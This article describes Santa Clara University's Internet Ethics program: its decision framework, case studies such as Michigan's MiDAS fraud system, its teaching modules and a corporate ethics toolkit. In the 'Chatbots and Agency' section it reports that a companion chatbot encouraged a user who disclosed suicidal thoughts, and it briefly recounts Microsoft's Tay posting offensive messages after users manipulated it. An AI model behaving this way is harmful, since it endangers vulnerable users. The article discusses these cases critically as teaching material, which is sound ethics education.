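# Irina Raicu's Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University: case studies, teaching modules and public events

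## What is the Internet Ethics program, and how does it approach ethics?

The Internet Ethics program belongs to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in California's Silicon Valley. Applied ethics uses ethical ideas to analyse and guide particular decisions rather than to build moral theories. The program publishes short case studies about data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI), offers free teaching modules and company training materials, and holds public events. Irina Raicu directs the program and wrote many of the case studies. The philosopher Shannon Vallor is the main author of the teaching modules, and much of the rest is joint work.

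The Center is much older than the program. Santa Clara's president, William Rewak, launched it in 1986 with the philosopher Manuel Velasquez as founding director and seed money from Mike and Linda Markkula. Mike Markkula, who chaired Apple Computer at the time, worried that America was neglecting ethics education. In *A University Applied Ethics Center*, an account by the Center's own staff, Green, DeCosse and colleagues (2020) estimate that about 90 percent of staff effort goes to people and organizations outside the university. They date the Internet Ethics program to 2012, but a June 2014 Cascade PBS news report, *Who's responsible for tech industry ethics?*, describes it as three years old, which would put its start in 2011.

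Raicu told The Deep View, an AI news outlet, that the program did not exist before she took the job and that she was fairly free to decide what it should address. She began with privacy and cybersecurity. People were complaining then that law could not keep up with technology, and she answered that ethics could and should keep up while lawmakers did their work. She later moved from privacy to data ethics, then to algorithmic decisions and AI. She had practiced as an attorney and is a certified information privacy professional. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' profile *Irina Raicu*, she also sat on the first working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups.

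The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Internet Ethics* page now covers topics including AI, privacy, cybersecurity, social media and the digital divide. A sister program in Technology Ethics, which began in 2018, shares the work on software engineering and corporate ethics. Recent posts on Raicu's blog, *Internet Ethics*, are about the public case for AI data centers and why human welfare needs more discussion before "AI welfare" does.

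Raicu defines the field broadly enough to cover all this. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What is Internet Ethics?*, a video transcript, she describes internet ethics as the analysis of the internet's role in developing what philosophers call the good life, meaning the life people want for themselves and their society, and the kind of people they want to be. She asks whether the internet helps or hinders that, and whether it can remain a medium of free expression while becoming a tool of mass surveillance. She points to students, even in Silicon Valley, who sit in cars outside McDonald's because they have no other way to get online. She also warns that data about people seems misleadingly objective and complete, while institutions rely on it to decide who gets bail, a job or insurance.

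### The Framework

The program works through such questions using the general method in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making* ("the Framework"), a sequence of questions that starts with spotting an ethical issue and ends with reviewing the outcome. The Center's *An Ethical Decision-Making Framework*, a page for computing instructors, advises printing the Framework and handing it to students before they discuss a case.

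To illustrate the steps, suppose a city can afford one broadband project. The city could speed up service for 50,000 households that are already online or connect 2,000 that have no service.

The official in charge begins by identifying the ethical issue, asking whether the decision could harm some group or benefit people unevenly, and whether it involves more than legality and efficiency. Here the answer to both questions is yes, and the choice is between two goods. The official then gathers the facts and notes what nobody has yet established, such as whether the 2,000 have no service because they lack cable or because they can't afford it. Next, the official lists the stakeholders, meaning anyone whose interests the decision affects, directly or indirectly, including people who never use the product. The official also checks whether anyone has consulted the stakeholders, and whether there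 is a more inventive option than the two being considered.

The official then evaluates the options through six ethical lenses, each of which brings out different features of a case. Under the rights lens, the best option is the one that most respects people's moral rights, such as the right to be told the truth or to have some privacy, because nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The justice lens is about giving people what they are due, which can mean equal treatment, treatment according to need or merit, the repair of past wrongs, or a fairer design of society's basic institutions. The utilitarian lens focuses on consequences and favors the greatest balance of good over harm for as many stakeholders as possible. The common good lens starts from the idea that life in community is good in itself, and focuses on the shared conditions of that life, such as clean air, courts and public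 schools. With the virtue lens, the official considers what sort of person would make this choice and whether that is a person worth becoming. The care ethics lens is rooted in relationships, and involves listening to particular people in their particular circumstances instead of only following rules or calculating benefits.

Readers new to the subject may confuse the utilitarian and common good lenses because both concern everybody, but only a utilitarian adds up gains and losses person by person. By that method, a small improvement for 50,000 households might outweigh a large one for 2,000. Under the common good lens, if schools, employers and public offices all assume that everyone is online, then access has become a condition of belonging to the city, and the city as a whole lacks that access as long as 2,000 households are cut off. The two lenses can still support the same decision,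 since a careful utilitarian would count the wider benefits of connecting everyone, but the reasons would differ.

The official then chooses an option and tests it by imagining what a respected person or a public audience would think of it. In the same step, the official considers how to carry it out with the most care for the stakeholders. The last step is to implement the decision and then review how it turned out, what it taught and what needs following up. The order is not strict. Kwan, McLean and Raicu explain in *Introduction to "A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making"* (November 2021) that a lens may reveal stakeholders the user had missed, and the user then goes back for more facts.

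Raicu contributed to the current version of *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, dated November 5, 2021. The credits list ten primary contributors without specifying what each person did. The May 2009 version (Velasquez, Moberg and colleagues, 2009) included five approaches, but not care ethics or the question about uneven benefits. Neither Raicu nor Kwan was among its contributors.

### Ethics as something to practice

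A list of things that ethics is not comes before the lenses. Ethics is not feeling, because some people feel good while doing wrong, or religion, because many people without one act ethically. Law can lag behind new problems, or become corrupt and serve narrow groups. Custom can also be unethical, and science can inform a choice but cannot by itself tell anyone what they ought to do. *Ethics in Technology Practice* (Vallor, Green and Raicu, 2018), the Center's collection for training inside technology companies, adds misunderstandings more typical of an office, such as the idea that ethics is corporate compliance or a list of prohibitions.

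Vallor and colleagues compare ethical issues to birds, which are everywhere, in great variety, and hard to spot even in plain sight. Birds gather in certain places, so a person who knows those places can expect them. A group finds more of them than one person does, and the people who notice them are mostly those in the habit of looking. Most expert birdwatchers are not ornithologists. Likewise, they argue, an engineer can get good at noticing ethical issues without being a scholar of moral philosophy, using theory as a field guide. Raicu had made a related argument in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Three Recent Calls for a Tech Code of Ethics*, where she calls professional codes useful but often vague, so that technologists need training in how to apply them.

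In *Ethical Lenses*, Vallor, Raicu and Green note that the theories they chose come largely from Western philosophy. Green and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the Center was determined to include more non-Western ethics. The 2021 revision added care ethics but no lens from a non-Western tradition.

The comparison with birdwatching also has a limit. A birdwatcher's job is done once the bird is identified, but a person who has identified an ethical issue still has to decide what to do about it.

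### Six lenses and no ranking

After the evaluation, the broadband official may find that the utilitarian lens favors the upgrade while the justice lens favors the 2,000 households. The Framework does not rank one lens above the other. It says that people may disagree about the content of a lens and that different lenses may lead to different answers.

Bioethicists have argued for decades over one method of this kind, principlism, in which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress analyze medical cases using four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that such principles are at best checklists of things worth remembering. Dale (2023), in *A Critique of Principlism*, takes up their objection and compares principlism to a flashlight because it lights up the morally important features of a case but gives no guidance for deciding between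 them. The dispute continues in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, where Annoni (2026) reassesses the critique and holds that no critics did more than Gert, Clouser and their colleague Charles Culver to shape how principlism developed.

A more practical worry is that in some dilemmas a person can pick the outcome first and then find an ethical framework to justify it, as Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) point out in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. Having six lenses to choose from should make this even easier.

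Kwan, McLean and Raicu write that the Framework is "not an ethics algorithm; there is no such thing." Users look through all six lenses rather than choosing one, and decide for themselves how to balance conflicting considerations. The Center held this position well before 2021; Velasquez, Andre and colleagues wrote in *Thinking Ethically* that the method is not meant to provide automatic solutions.

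This is a good reply to the demand for a verdict. A theory with a single master principle is supposed to give an answer in every case. But *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* examines the thesis that morality cannot be captured in a code, and if that thesis is true, such theories are in serious trouble. Theories with several non-absolute principles do not obviously share the problem, so the Framework's lack of a ranking may reflect the nature of ethics rather than a defect.

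The reply is less effective against rationalization. Going through every lens and imagining what a respected person would think both make it harder to hide an inconvenient consideration. But Kohno and colleagues also advise decision-makers to write down what they stand to gain and to do the analysis before deciding. The Framework does put the analysis before the decision, but it has no question about the user's own interests. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date could answer every question without mentioning the bonus.

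It is also not quite clear what makes a judgment good. Kwan and colleagues say the aim is decisions that fit users' own values better and that users are less likely to regret. A year earlier, Green and colleagues, including McLean and Raicu, had set a higher standard: "Right answers can be found," or at least best possible ones, and they bind people regardless of what they want. The two positions are compatible, since a right answer can exist without a procedure for producing it. Still, a person with bad values can act on them without regret, and the Framework's remark about people who feel good while doing wrong applies to that case.

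### Ethics or power?

Another group of critics thinks the whole vocabulary of ethics is a mistake. Their distrust dates back to at least 2019, when Metcalf, Moss and boyd's *Owning Ethics* described ethics as arguably the hottest product in Silicon Valley's hype cycle. In 2021, MIT Technology Review ran an interview with the AI scholar Kate Crawford under the headline *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*. Crawford has called ethics necessary but not sufficient. She is concerned that companies seldom face consequences for breaking the principles they publish, while AI continues to amplify the power of those who deploy it.

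D'Ignazio and Klein make the case at length in *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, a chapter of their 2020 book *Data Feminism*. They compare two maps of Detroit. One, from 1939, marked Black neighborhoods in red as bad risks for home loans. The other, from 1971, showed where white commuters had run over Black children. Gwendolyn Warren, a local organizer, led the young Black residents and academic geographers who made it. The maps used much the same technique but differed in who made them and whose interests they served. D'Ignazio and Klein draw a parallel with the scores that courts use to predict reoffending, which are based on data from an unequal society. Evening out the results between groups does not by itself address the cause of the inequality. They therefore advise data scientists, as a review in American Scientist summarizes it, to focus on justice instead of ethics.

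In *When It's About Power/Justice/Human Rights, It IS about Ethics* (September 2023), Raicu and Kwan reply to the slogans without naming particular critics. They concede that who holds power is mainly a question for political science, sociology and similar fields, but argue that who *should* hold it, and which uses of it are legitimate, are ethical questions. Replacing "ethics" with "justice" either narrows the discussion or stretches "justice" to include rights, consequences and virtues, which makes it another word for ethics. Human rights law also leaves questions open, such as what to do when rights conflict and where their moral authority comes from. They think the critics are really objecting to a particular way of doing ethics, one that is not political enough and that helps companies avoid regulation.

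Raicu and Kwan are right about the concept of ethics. D'Ignazio and Klein's comparison of the maps works only because readers judge the 1939 map to be unjust, and that is a moral judgment. But Raicu and Kwan concede that there are bad ways of doing ethics, so practice matters too, and the program's record there is mixed. The program does address power and justice. Its 2018 company materials list the concentration of wealth and power among the growing concerns in technology, and describe design decisions as lying with an "increasingly elite few." Its justice lens extends to the basic structure of society.

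The Framework's questions, however, are written for the person making the decision. They lead the broadband official to check that the 2,000 households have been heard, but not to ask whether those households should make the decision themselves or be able to refuse it. In the projects D'Ignazio and Klein favor, members of the marginalized group lead from the start and own the data, and the experts assist. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) applies a similar approach to companies. It advises product managers to ask how an AI system shifts power, rather than whether it is good or fair, and to discuss openly what their company is unwilling to do. Such questions would fit fairly easily into the Framework's second step.

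The Center's public role may be harder to reconcile with the demands of critics who want ethicists to side with the weaker party. Green and colleagues describe the Center as a non-partisan "honest broker" and acknowledge the drawback that it takes no position on disputes such as the unionization of Santa Clara's adjunct faculty, who teach without tenure. Staying neutral does help the Center when it wants opponents to appear together in public.

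## How do the case studies on data, algorithms and AI work?

A typical case study in the program consists of a page or two of facts, mostly from news reports and company statements, and three to five discussion questions. Readers usually have to list the stakeholders and apply the ethical lenses, and sometimes have to say which values conflict. The case studies do not take sides or give a model answer. According to the Markkula Center's *Case Studies* page, they let students practice spotting ethical issues and analyzing them with the Framework.

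Most cases are about real events, though some leave out names. In Raicu's *Emotion Recognition and Smart Cities*, a company offers a large American city continuous reports on its residents' feelings, which software would infer from street camera footage. Her *Kids, Exercise, and Technology* is about a fitness watch for children. The Markkula Center's *Internet Ethics Cases* page also lists cases on the emissions from AI image generators and on AI-generated voices in entertainment.

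### The template

*A Template for Technology Ethics Case Studies* (March 2019), by lead author Brian Patrick Green and Raicu, explains how to write such a case. They start from the old saying "Circumstances make the case," so a writer should include the details that matter and few that don't. Because a case is a story, they group more than 50 prompts under seven question words.

The "when" prompts cover whether the decision-makers had time to think and whether people at the time knew about this kind of problem. The "where" prompts include jurisdiction and how far the decision-makers were from the people affected. Location is hard to define for an online product, since it could be where developers build the product or everywhere it has an impact. Under "what," the writer compares what people were trying to do with what they achieved, and notes the relevant laws and any conflicts of interest.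 Under "who," the writer distinguishes the people who acted from those they acted upon and those with legitimate authority to decide. The writer then considers which details are essential or missing and which options were open. The writer also considers how earlier decisions, bias or unequal power led to the situation, and why the parties acted as they did.

The prompts about conflicts of interest and legitimate authority cover two matters that the Framework's own questions neglect. But the prompts are for the case writer, so a student who reads the finished case will think about these matters only if the writer includes the relevant facts.

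Green and Raicu advise that discussion questions should direct people to particular issues but leave room for analysis the author did not foresee. In practice, the case studies combine broad, standard questions about stakeholders and lenses with one or two focused questions written for the particular case.

### A worked case: unemployment fraud in Michigan

Raicu's *Automation and Accountability* (June 2022) is about the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state used to detect unemployment fraud. Quoting the Detroit Free Press, she reports that the state wrongly accused at least 20,000 residents, and possibly as many as 40,000, between 2013 and 2015. MiDAS ran without human supervision and had an error rate as high as 93 percent. People faced high penalties, and the state took money from some people's wages and tax refunds. By May 2020, refunds to some of them had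 reached $20 million, and lawsuits seeking more were continuing. The account is about 400 words long. Raicu's three discussion questions are about the stakeholders, the causes of an "accountability gap," and what each of the six lenses highlights.

Her figures hold up fairly well. The 93 percent comes from a partial review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and overturned 20,965. The full results appeared that August in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of another 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total. Some people had more than one case, so the number of people was smaller, probably above 30,000 and within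 Raicu's range. The agency put the refunds at $20.8 million.

The same review includes an important detail missing from the case. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended any fraud. Many of them did owe the state some money.

Raicu wrote while the main lawsuits were still open. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, a law review article, traces how they went:

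- A federal suit ended in 2017 when the state agreed to stop automated fraud findings and have a person review every allegation. Litigation over whether the state has kept that agreement was continuing in 2025.
- *Bauserman*, a class action against the agency, ended in a $20 million settlement. The parties announced it in October 2022, four months after Raicu's case appeared, and the court gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) put the number of people sharing it at about 3,200. This money is separate from the earlier refunds, though the two sums are nearly the same.
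- *Cahoo* was against state officials and three contractors. It appears to be the suit that, as Raicu mentions, a federal judge allowed to proceed in March 2021. The courts later dismissed the officials, and two contractors settled for $120,000 and $60,000.
- *Saunders*, for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were over, led to a $55 million settlement that was awaiting approval in April 2025.

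Raicu does not explain how the errors arose, and the lenses are hard to use without knowing that. Gilman explains that MiDAS averaged a person's quarterly earnings over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a roofer earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job. MiDAS would show him earning $500 every week, so his truthful report of no income in the last eight weeks would look like a lie. The system would then post a questionnaire to his online account, which he might have had no reason to open for a long time, because the system searched back over six years of claims. If he didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The letters that followed gave no factual basis and often went to the wrong address, and most people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

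Brian Russell, an electrician profiled in Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers*, learned of the state's claim against him when his 2015 tax refund disappeared. The claim was for about $22,000, made up of a supposed $4,300 overpayment, a 400 percent penalty and interest.

### One set of answers

Raicu supplies no analysis of the case. What follows is one possible answer to her questions, not hers.

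The obvious stakeholders are the claimants, the agency and the companies that built MiDAS. Claimants' families and creditors are easier to miss, as are employers, whose taxes pay for the benefits and whose wage reports MiDAS compared with the claimants' own. Raicu cites Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), which notes that the plan also involved cutting more than 400 agency jobs, about a third of the staff. Anyone who works in Michigan may also need unemployment benefits one day.

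Under the rights lens, the worst problem is that people lost money before anyone told them what they were accused of or heard their side. A lower error rate would not have fixed this, because even people who committed fraud have a right to a hearing. The justice lens focuses more on what people deserved. It was fair to ask for overpayments back, but a 400 percent penalty is a punishment for dishonesty, and MiDAS could not distinguish dishonesty from a mistake.

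A utilitarian might begin with the agency's income from fraud findings, which Charette reports rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Most of that income was only a transfer from claimants to the state, so it hardly counts as a gain in overall welfare. The utilitarian has to weigh the real benefits, lower staff costs and the detection of actual fraud, against foreclosures, bankruptcies and lost jobs. Those harms are difficult to total. Gilman gives the number of bankruptcies as more than 1,000 in one passage and more than 11,000 in another.

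Under the common good lens, unemployment insurance itself is at stake. Fraud drains a fund that anyone might need, so the agency was right to look for it. But if people become afraid to claim benefits, the insurance no longer protects them.

The virtue lens focuses on the officials' conduct. Suspected fraud grew fivefold soon after the launch, and a humble official would have asked whether the new software was wrong before concluding that it had uncovered so much fraud. Charette writes that the agency instead defended MiDAS against internal warnings. Care ethics draws attention to the help line, where more than 90 percent of calls went unanswered. The agency had laid off nearly all its fraud investigators, so few people were left to listen to someone like Russell, who was cutting back on his diabetes treatment to make ends meet.

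All six lenses therefore provide reasons not to penalize people without human review, but the reasons differ. Even an accurate version of MiDAS would be unacceptable under the rights lens, while a utilitarian might accept it.

Raicu takes the phrase "accountability gap" from a Time magazine article on similar systems in several states. Officials blamed the unknowable nature of the algorithms, and neither the designers nor the state took responsibility for the decisions. One cause in Michigan was that contractors wrote the software and the agency used it to accuse people. H. V. Jagadish, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Engineering that a state in this position basically has to take the provider's word for how a system works. The layoffs were another cause, since they removed the people best placed to notice the errors. Describing MiDAS itself as the accuser,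 as much of the reporting does, probably makes the gap worse, because the agency made the accusations and did not check them.

The lawsuits provided only part of the accountability that was needed. The state paid tens of millions of dollars, but the two contractors paid a combined $180,000, and the officials were no longer in the case by then. The agency also got new leadership in 2017. Its new head, Michelle Beebe, said in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's announcement of the review that her approach was to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit." That may be a sensible way to run an agency, but it doesn't hold anyone responsible for the problems.

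### Faces, chatbots and avatars

Raicu's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* (January 2020) is more evenly balanced than the Michigan case, in which it is hard to find anyone who meant well and has a strong defense. Researchers had found that commercial facial recognition systems misidentified the gender of up to 7 percent of lighter-skinned women and up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of one million annotated face images, to help researchers make such systems fairer.

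Raicu follows the press coverage in order, so readers first see the dataset presented as progress. They then learn that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and that some of the photographers were "surprised and disconcerted," as NBC News reported that March. Getting a picture removed was almost impossible. Even a successful request would not affect the copies that IBM had already shared, and about 250 organizations had asked for access.

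The images had Creative Commons licenses, which permit reuse on certain terms. But the photographer grants the license, and the person in the picture may not know about it. The rights lens therefore gives a reason to object to how IBM assembled its dataset, even though the justice lens supports making the dataset more varied. Raicu asks whether the conflicting values can be reconciled. They probably can, since IBM could have recruited volunteers, though it would likely have ended up with far fewer faces.

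Raicu's *Chatbots and Agency* (March 2025) is based on an MIT Technology Review article about a man who was testing companion chatbots. When he told one he was thinking about suicide, it encouraged him. A second chatbot from the same company, on its default settings, did the same and later sent him unprompted supportive messages, through a feature the company advertised as giving chatbots "more agency." The case opens with crisis line details, and Raicu's questions are mainly about what the company said afterwards.

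One representative told the user that the company did not want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts." Another argued that blindly refusing to discuss sensitive topics can do serious harm. The second reply has some merit, because a user in distress may take a refusal as rejection, but it does not explain why the product encouraged him. The first reply treats the chatbot as a speaker with a right to free expression, but the company was deciding what its own product should generate, not silencing someone who had something to say. Talk of the chatbot's thoughts also draws attention away from the people who designed it, much as officials in the Time article had blamed their algorithms. Raicu asks how the company's values show up in its design choices, and whether those choices really give a chatbot agency.

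Raicu's *Meeting Avatars* (June 2025) discusses a video-conferencing company's chief executive who appeared on an earnings call as an avatar and predicted that people would send "digital twins" to meetings. Each twin would depend on a language model built from its owner's data. The owner could then spend more time with family or helping the community. Raicu asks whether avatars would support those values, and whether a digital twin is possible at all.

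Both are open to doubt. The saved hour goes to the family only if the employer doesn't fill it with other work, and the executive was talking about technology, not working hours or contracts. As for the word "twin," a human twin is a separate person who can make a promise and be held to it. An avatar might imitate how its owner talks, but if it agreed to a deadline, the owner would still have to decide whether to honor it.

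### How the cases have changed

The case studies' subjects have changed with the technology, from datasets and street sensors around 2019 and 2020 to government algorithms in 2022 and chatbots and digital likenesses since 2025. The questions have changed too. The IBM case used five ethical lenses, and later cases add care ethics, following the Framework's 2021 revision. In 2025 Raicu began asking readers to identify the values in companies' statements about their products, which is useful because readers learn to treat a press statement as an ethical argument they can test.

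More recent questions come closer to asking for a decision. In *Prompt Privacy* (July 2025), which covers what happens to the personal information people type into chatbots, Raicu asks which stakeholders should educate users, and whether some settings call for restrictions on chatbots or on the reuse of prompts. Her *Consent and Consequences* (July 2026) goes further. In 2021, Scott Adams, creator of the comic strip *Dilbert*, gave anyone "explicit permission" to make an AI version of him. After he died in January 2026, two fans launched a podcast with an "AI Scott Adams." His family called it a violation and asked them to stop.

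Raicu asks whether the creators should comply with the family's request, and which further facts would help. It would matter, for instance, whether Adams changed his mind after 2021, and whether he had foreseen strangers attributing new opinions to him. Unlike the people in the IBM case, who had never agreed to a use of their faces, Adams did agree, and the dispute is over how much his agreement covers.

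Students have written some of the other recent cases. *HALoN and Crisis Communication Networks* (June 2026), by Sahana Chandramohan, describes an emergency messaging network that works without phone or internet service. Chandramohan was a 2025–26 student fellow at the Markkula Center, according to the Center's *Sahana Chandramohan* page, and also wrote a research paper on the system. *Ethics of AI in Scientific Research*, by another student, Angelina Graf, is about an AI tool for detecting early signs of neurodegenerative disease.

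### What a short case gains and loses

The cases are easy to reuse because they are short. The National Convergence Technology Center, which is funded by the US National Science Foundation, compiled a four-case handout that appears in ATE Community's *Data and AI Ethics Case Study #1*. One case draws on Raicu's 2019 study of smart lampposts and another on a virtual reality case that Erick Ramirez wrote for the program. The other two draw on news articles about China's social credit system and software that recognizes genetic disorders from faces. All four have the same three questions, including the familiar ones on stakeholders and lenses. The method therefore works with almost any news story, but the handout loses the focused questions that Green and Raicu recommend. The handout is evidence that instructors elsewhere use the material, but not of how many do or what their students learn.

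Short case studies can leave out useful context, which is clearest where two writers have covered the same event. Raicu (2022), in *Learning from Tay's Encounter with Social Media*, gives three short paragraphs to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. She quotes the company's wish to have "a broader group of people" talk to it. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a seven-page case from the University of Texas, also quotes what Microsoft said just before that: it had built in filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot. Those details make Microsoft look like a company whose precautions failed rather than a careless one. The omission matters little for Raicu's purpose, since her questions are about the habits and virtues that social media encourages in its users.

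It matters more in the Michigan case, where readers learn the outcome but little about the choice that officials faced. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes that choice. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 percent, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Charette harshly criticizes MiDAS but calls its original objectives reasonable. Deciding in 2012 which safeguards to pay for, with that debt outstanding, would be harder than condemning the system in hindsight, and closer to what the Framework is for.

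Technical detail can also change the answer. In this case, 44 percent of the findings that had gone to an investigator were also wrong. Those may have been harder cases, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but human review was clearly not enough while the data and the averaging formula were faulty. Most readers will probably still propose putting a person back in charge. Chandramohan shows that case studies have room for such detail. She explains how the network decides which messages to send first and that it has no encryption or check on a sender's identity, so students can discuss specific repairs. Her case is much longer than most of Raicu's, and readers without some background in networking may struggle with it.

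An instructor can get some of both by borrowing the question about missing facts from the Scott Adams case. Students would read the short Michigan case, list what else they need to know, and propose a remedy before receiving the review figures and the agency's budget.

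## What do the teaching modules and company materials ask people to do?

An instructor who uses one of Raicu's case studies has to build a lesson around it. The Markkula Center's three teaching modules, all by Vallor, supply more of the lesson. Each contains reading, homework assignments and case studies that an instructor can use in an existing course on software engineering, data science or cybersecurity.

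### The classroom modules

The first module, on software engineering, grew out of a panel on how engineering ethics relates to "privacy by design," the practice of building privacy protection into a product from the start. Raicu recalls in *New Teaching Modules on Data Ethics and Cybersecurity Ethics* (February 2018) that several people at the Center wanted to continue that conversation with software engineering students and practitioners.

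The module is designed for introductory engineering courses rather than a separate ethics course. Raicu calls this a leap of faith, because engineering professors would have to be willing to lead the discussion and feel comfortable doing so. She and her colleagues believed those professors were in the best position to lead it. Students can discuss the ethics of releasing untested code in the same week that they learn how to test it, but an engineer may not notice when an ethical discussion has become shallow. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics tells instructors that neither they nor their students need any training in ethical theory.

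By February 2018, more than 100 instructors in the US and 16 other countries had asked for and received permission to use all or part of the first module. The number of requests does not show how much of the module each instructor taught, or to how many students. The requests encouraged the Center to publish the data and cybersecurity modules, with funding from Accenture Labs, part of the consulting firm Accenture.

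The data ethics module is about 60 pages long and has five parts. Part One covers the harms and benefits that data can bring. Part Two covers common challenges for people who work with data, and Part Three covers what they owe the public. Students don't reach general ethical frameworks until Part Four, and Part Five covers best practices. Six case studies accompany the practical parts.

Vallor's *An Introduction to Data Ethics* calls a harm or benefit "ethically significant" when it has a substantial possibility of affecting someone's chances of a good life, or a group's chances of living well together. Getting a Pepsi instead of a Coke doesn't qualify. Even a terrible tiger attack doesn't qualify, because nobody can expect a tiger to consider a person's welfare. Good intentions aren't enough to make a choice ethical, since people also cause great harm through negligence or bias.

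In the opening exercise, students read four short stories and decide which of the events might be the direct result of data practices:

- Rosalina, a law intern with a young child and a lot of debt, loses a promotion she deserved.
- John, who has an aggressive brain tumor, receives a customized treatment with a 75 percent chance of full remission.
- The Patels, who live on a floodplain in India, get several days' warning of a storm and leave in time.
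- Peter, a violent man on parole, finds out where his ex-wife and stepchildren live, although they have changed their names.

The answer is all four. Rosalina's firm might have ranked its staff with software trained on biased past decisions. John's doctors might have used an AI system that finds patterns in treatment records from around the world. Better analysis of weather data could explain the Patels' warning. Peter bought information from several data brokers and pieced it together.

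Unlike Raicu's cases, this exercise has a model answer, which students can find by reading on. Students practice the basic skill of tracing an event in someone's life back to a stranger's technical decision. Peter's story is probably the most instructive for future data workers, because neither the law nor the brokers' own policies barred them from selling to him. Two of the four stories end happily, which should keep students from treating data ethics as a list of warnings. But Vallor adds that nobody should be content for the good and bad effects to balance, since innovation is meant to make lives better.

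Few technical courses have time for 60 pages of ethics. Bemidji State University, which has evaluated modules on responsible computing, notes that limited class time may rule out an in-depth module. The Santa Clara modules can still be useful in such courses because instructors may use any part on its own.

### Materials for companies

The Center released *Ethics in Technology Practice* in August 2018 for working designers and engineers. According to Omidyar Network's *Ethics in Tech* (2018), Vallor wrote the tools with Green and Raicu. Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, paid for the work. Paula Goldman, who led the firm's technology and society lab, called it "an experimental intervention" with engineers in large companies.

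The collection includes the Framework, the ethical lenses, a teaching guide, sample slides, seven case studies, a list of best practices and a toolkit. Vallor and colleagues recommend that qualified technology ethicists lead the workshops, ideally people who have taught in industry. This standard is stricter than the one for the classroom modules, which makes some sense because a poor discussion in a company can affect a product.

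The toolkit consists of seven routines. Vallor, in *Ethical Toolkit*, illustrates each one with an invented company.

The most detailed is *ethical risk sweeping*. Vallor defines an ethical risk as a choice that may significantly harm people or other things of moral importance, such as ecosystems and democratic institutions, or that is likely to set off acute moral controversy. Sweeping means looking for such choices on a regular schedule. She compares it to penetration testing in cybersecurity, in which a company has testers attack its systems. Finding nothing is usually good news, but the company keeps testing.

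Her example is a company that makes wearable health devices. New employees attend a half-day workshop on the risks typical of their field, such as exposing where wearers go or encouraging obsessive self-monitoring. Project managers then run a sweep at four stages: the initial proposal, the prototype, beta testing with outside users, and quality assurance after the product ships. Each sweep involves a mandatory team meeting or its equivalent, where every member is expected to present some risks. The team assesses and records them all, even trivial or remote ones. A "no-go" risk ends the project, and the team has to monitor and reduce any other risk that remains significant. Managers note useful contributions in performance reviews.

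The project manager must also get opinions from outside the team at one or more stages, for example from a diverse focus group, beta testers, or ethicists and critics who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Requiring everyone to contribute should help with the common problem of people noticing something wrong but assuming a colleague will mention it. It may also lead employees to present trivial risks just to have something to contribute. Repeating the sweep is useful because some problems appear only when people start to use a product, and Vallor has teams assume they missed something the last time. The outside input is weaker than it looks, because a critic who has signed a non-disclosure agreement can warn the company but not the public, and the company can ignore the warning.

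### The other six tools

Risk sweeping deals with individual risks, but many disasters come from several small failures combined, which *pre-mortems and post-mortems* are meant to address. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed for ethical reasons and works out how that could have happened. In a post-mortem, it studies a real failure. In Vallor's invented example, a games company reviews a game that players condemned as a money-grab and discovers that employees had foreseen all the ethical problems. The creative, technical and marketing teams had communicated poorly, and team leaders had rewarded "cohesion" in a way that discouraged people from raising concerns. This is the most revealing of the seven examples because the employees already had the perceptiveness that ethics training tries to teach, but the company had no good way to act on it.

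*Expanding the ethical circle* is a remedy for teams that think too much alike, or that believe a company's only duty is to maximize profit within the law. The team asks whose interests it has assumed without consulting them. In the example, non-autistic designers of an app for young people with autism talk to autistic activists and care professionals. They learn that many autistic people do not see autism as a problem for technology to solve. The designers change some of their plans and keep consulting, but the company still makes the decisions. D'Ignazio and Klein's objection to designing for people rather than under their leadership would therefore apply here too.

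In *case-based analysis*, a team finds earlier cases like its own, lists the similarities and differences, looks at what people chose and how it turned out, and decides which lessons carry over. Vallor imagines a company designing an AI assistant for executives. Privacy matters more than it did for earlier assistants, since executives handle more sensitive information, and a female voice is more awkward because of the old stereotype of the secretary. The earlier products had little effect on jobs, but the team considers whether this one will be different. This matters because precedents are a poor guide to a product that can do much more than its predecessors.

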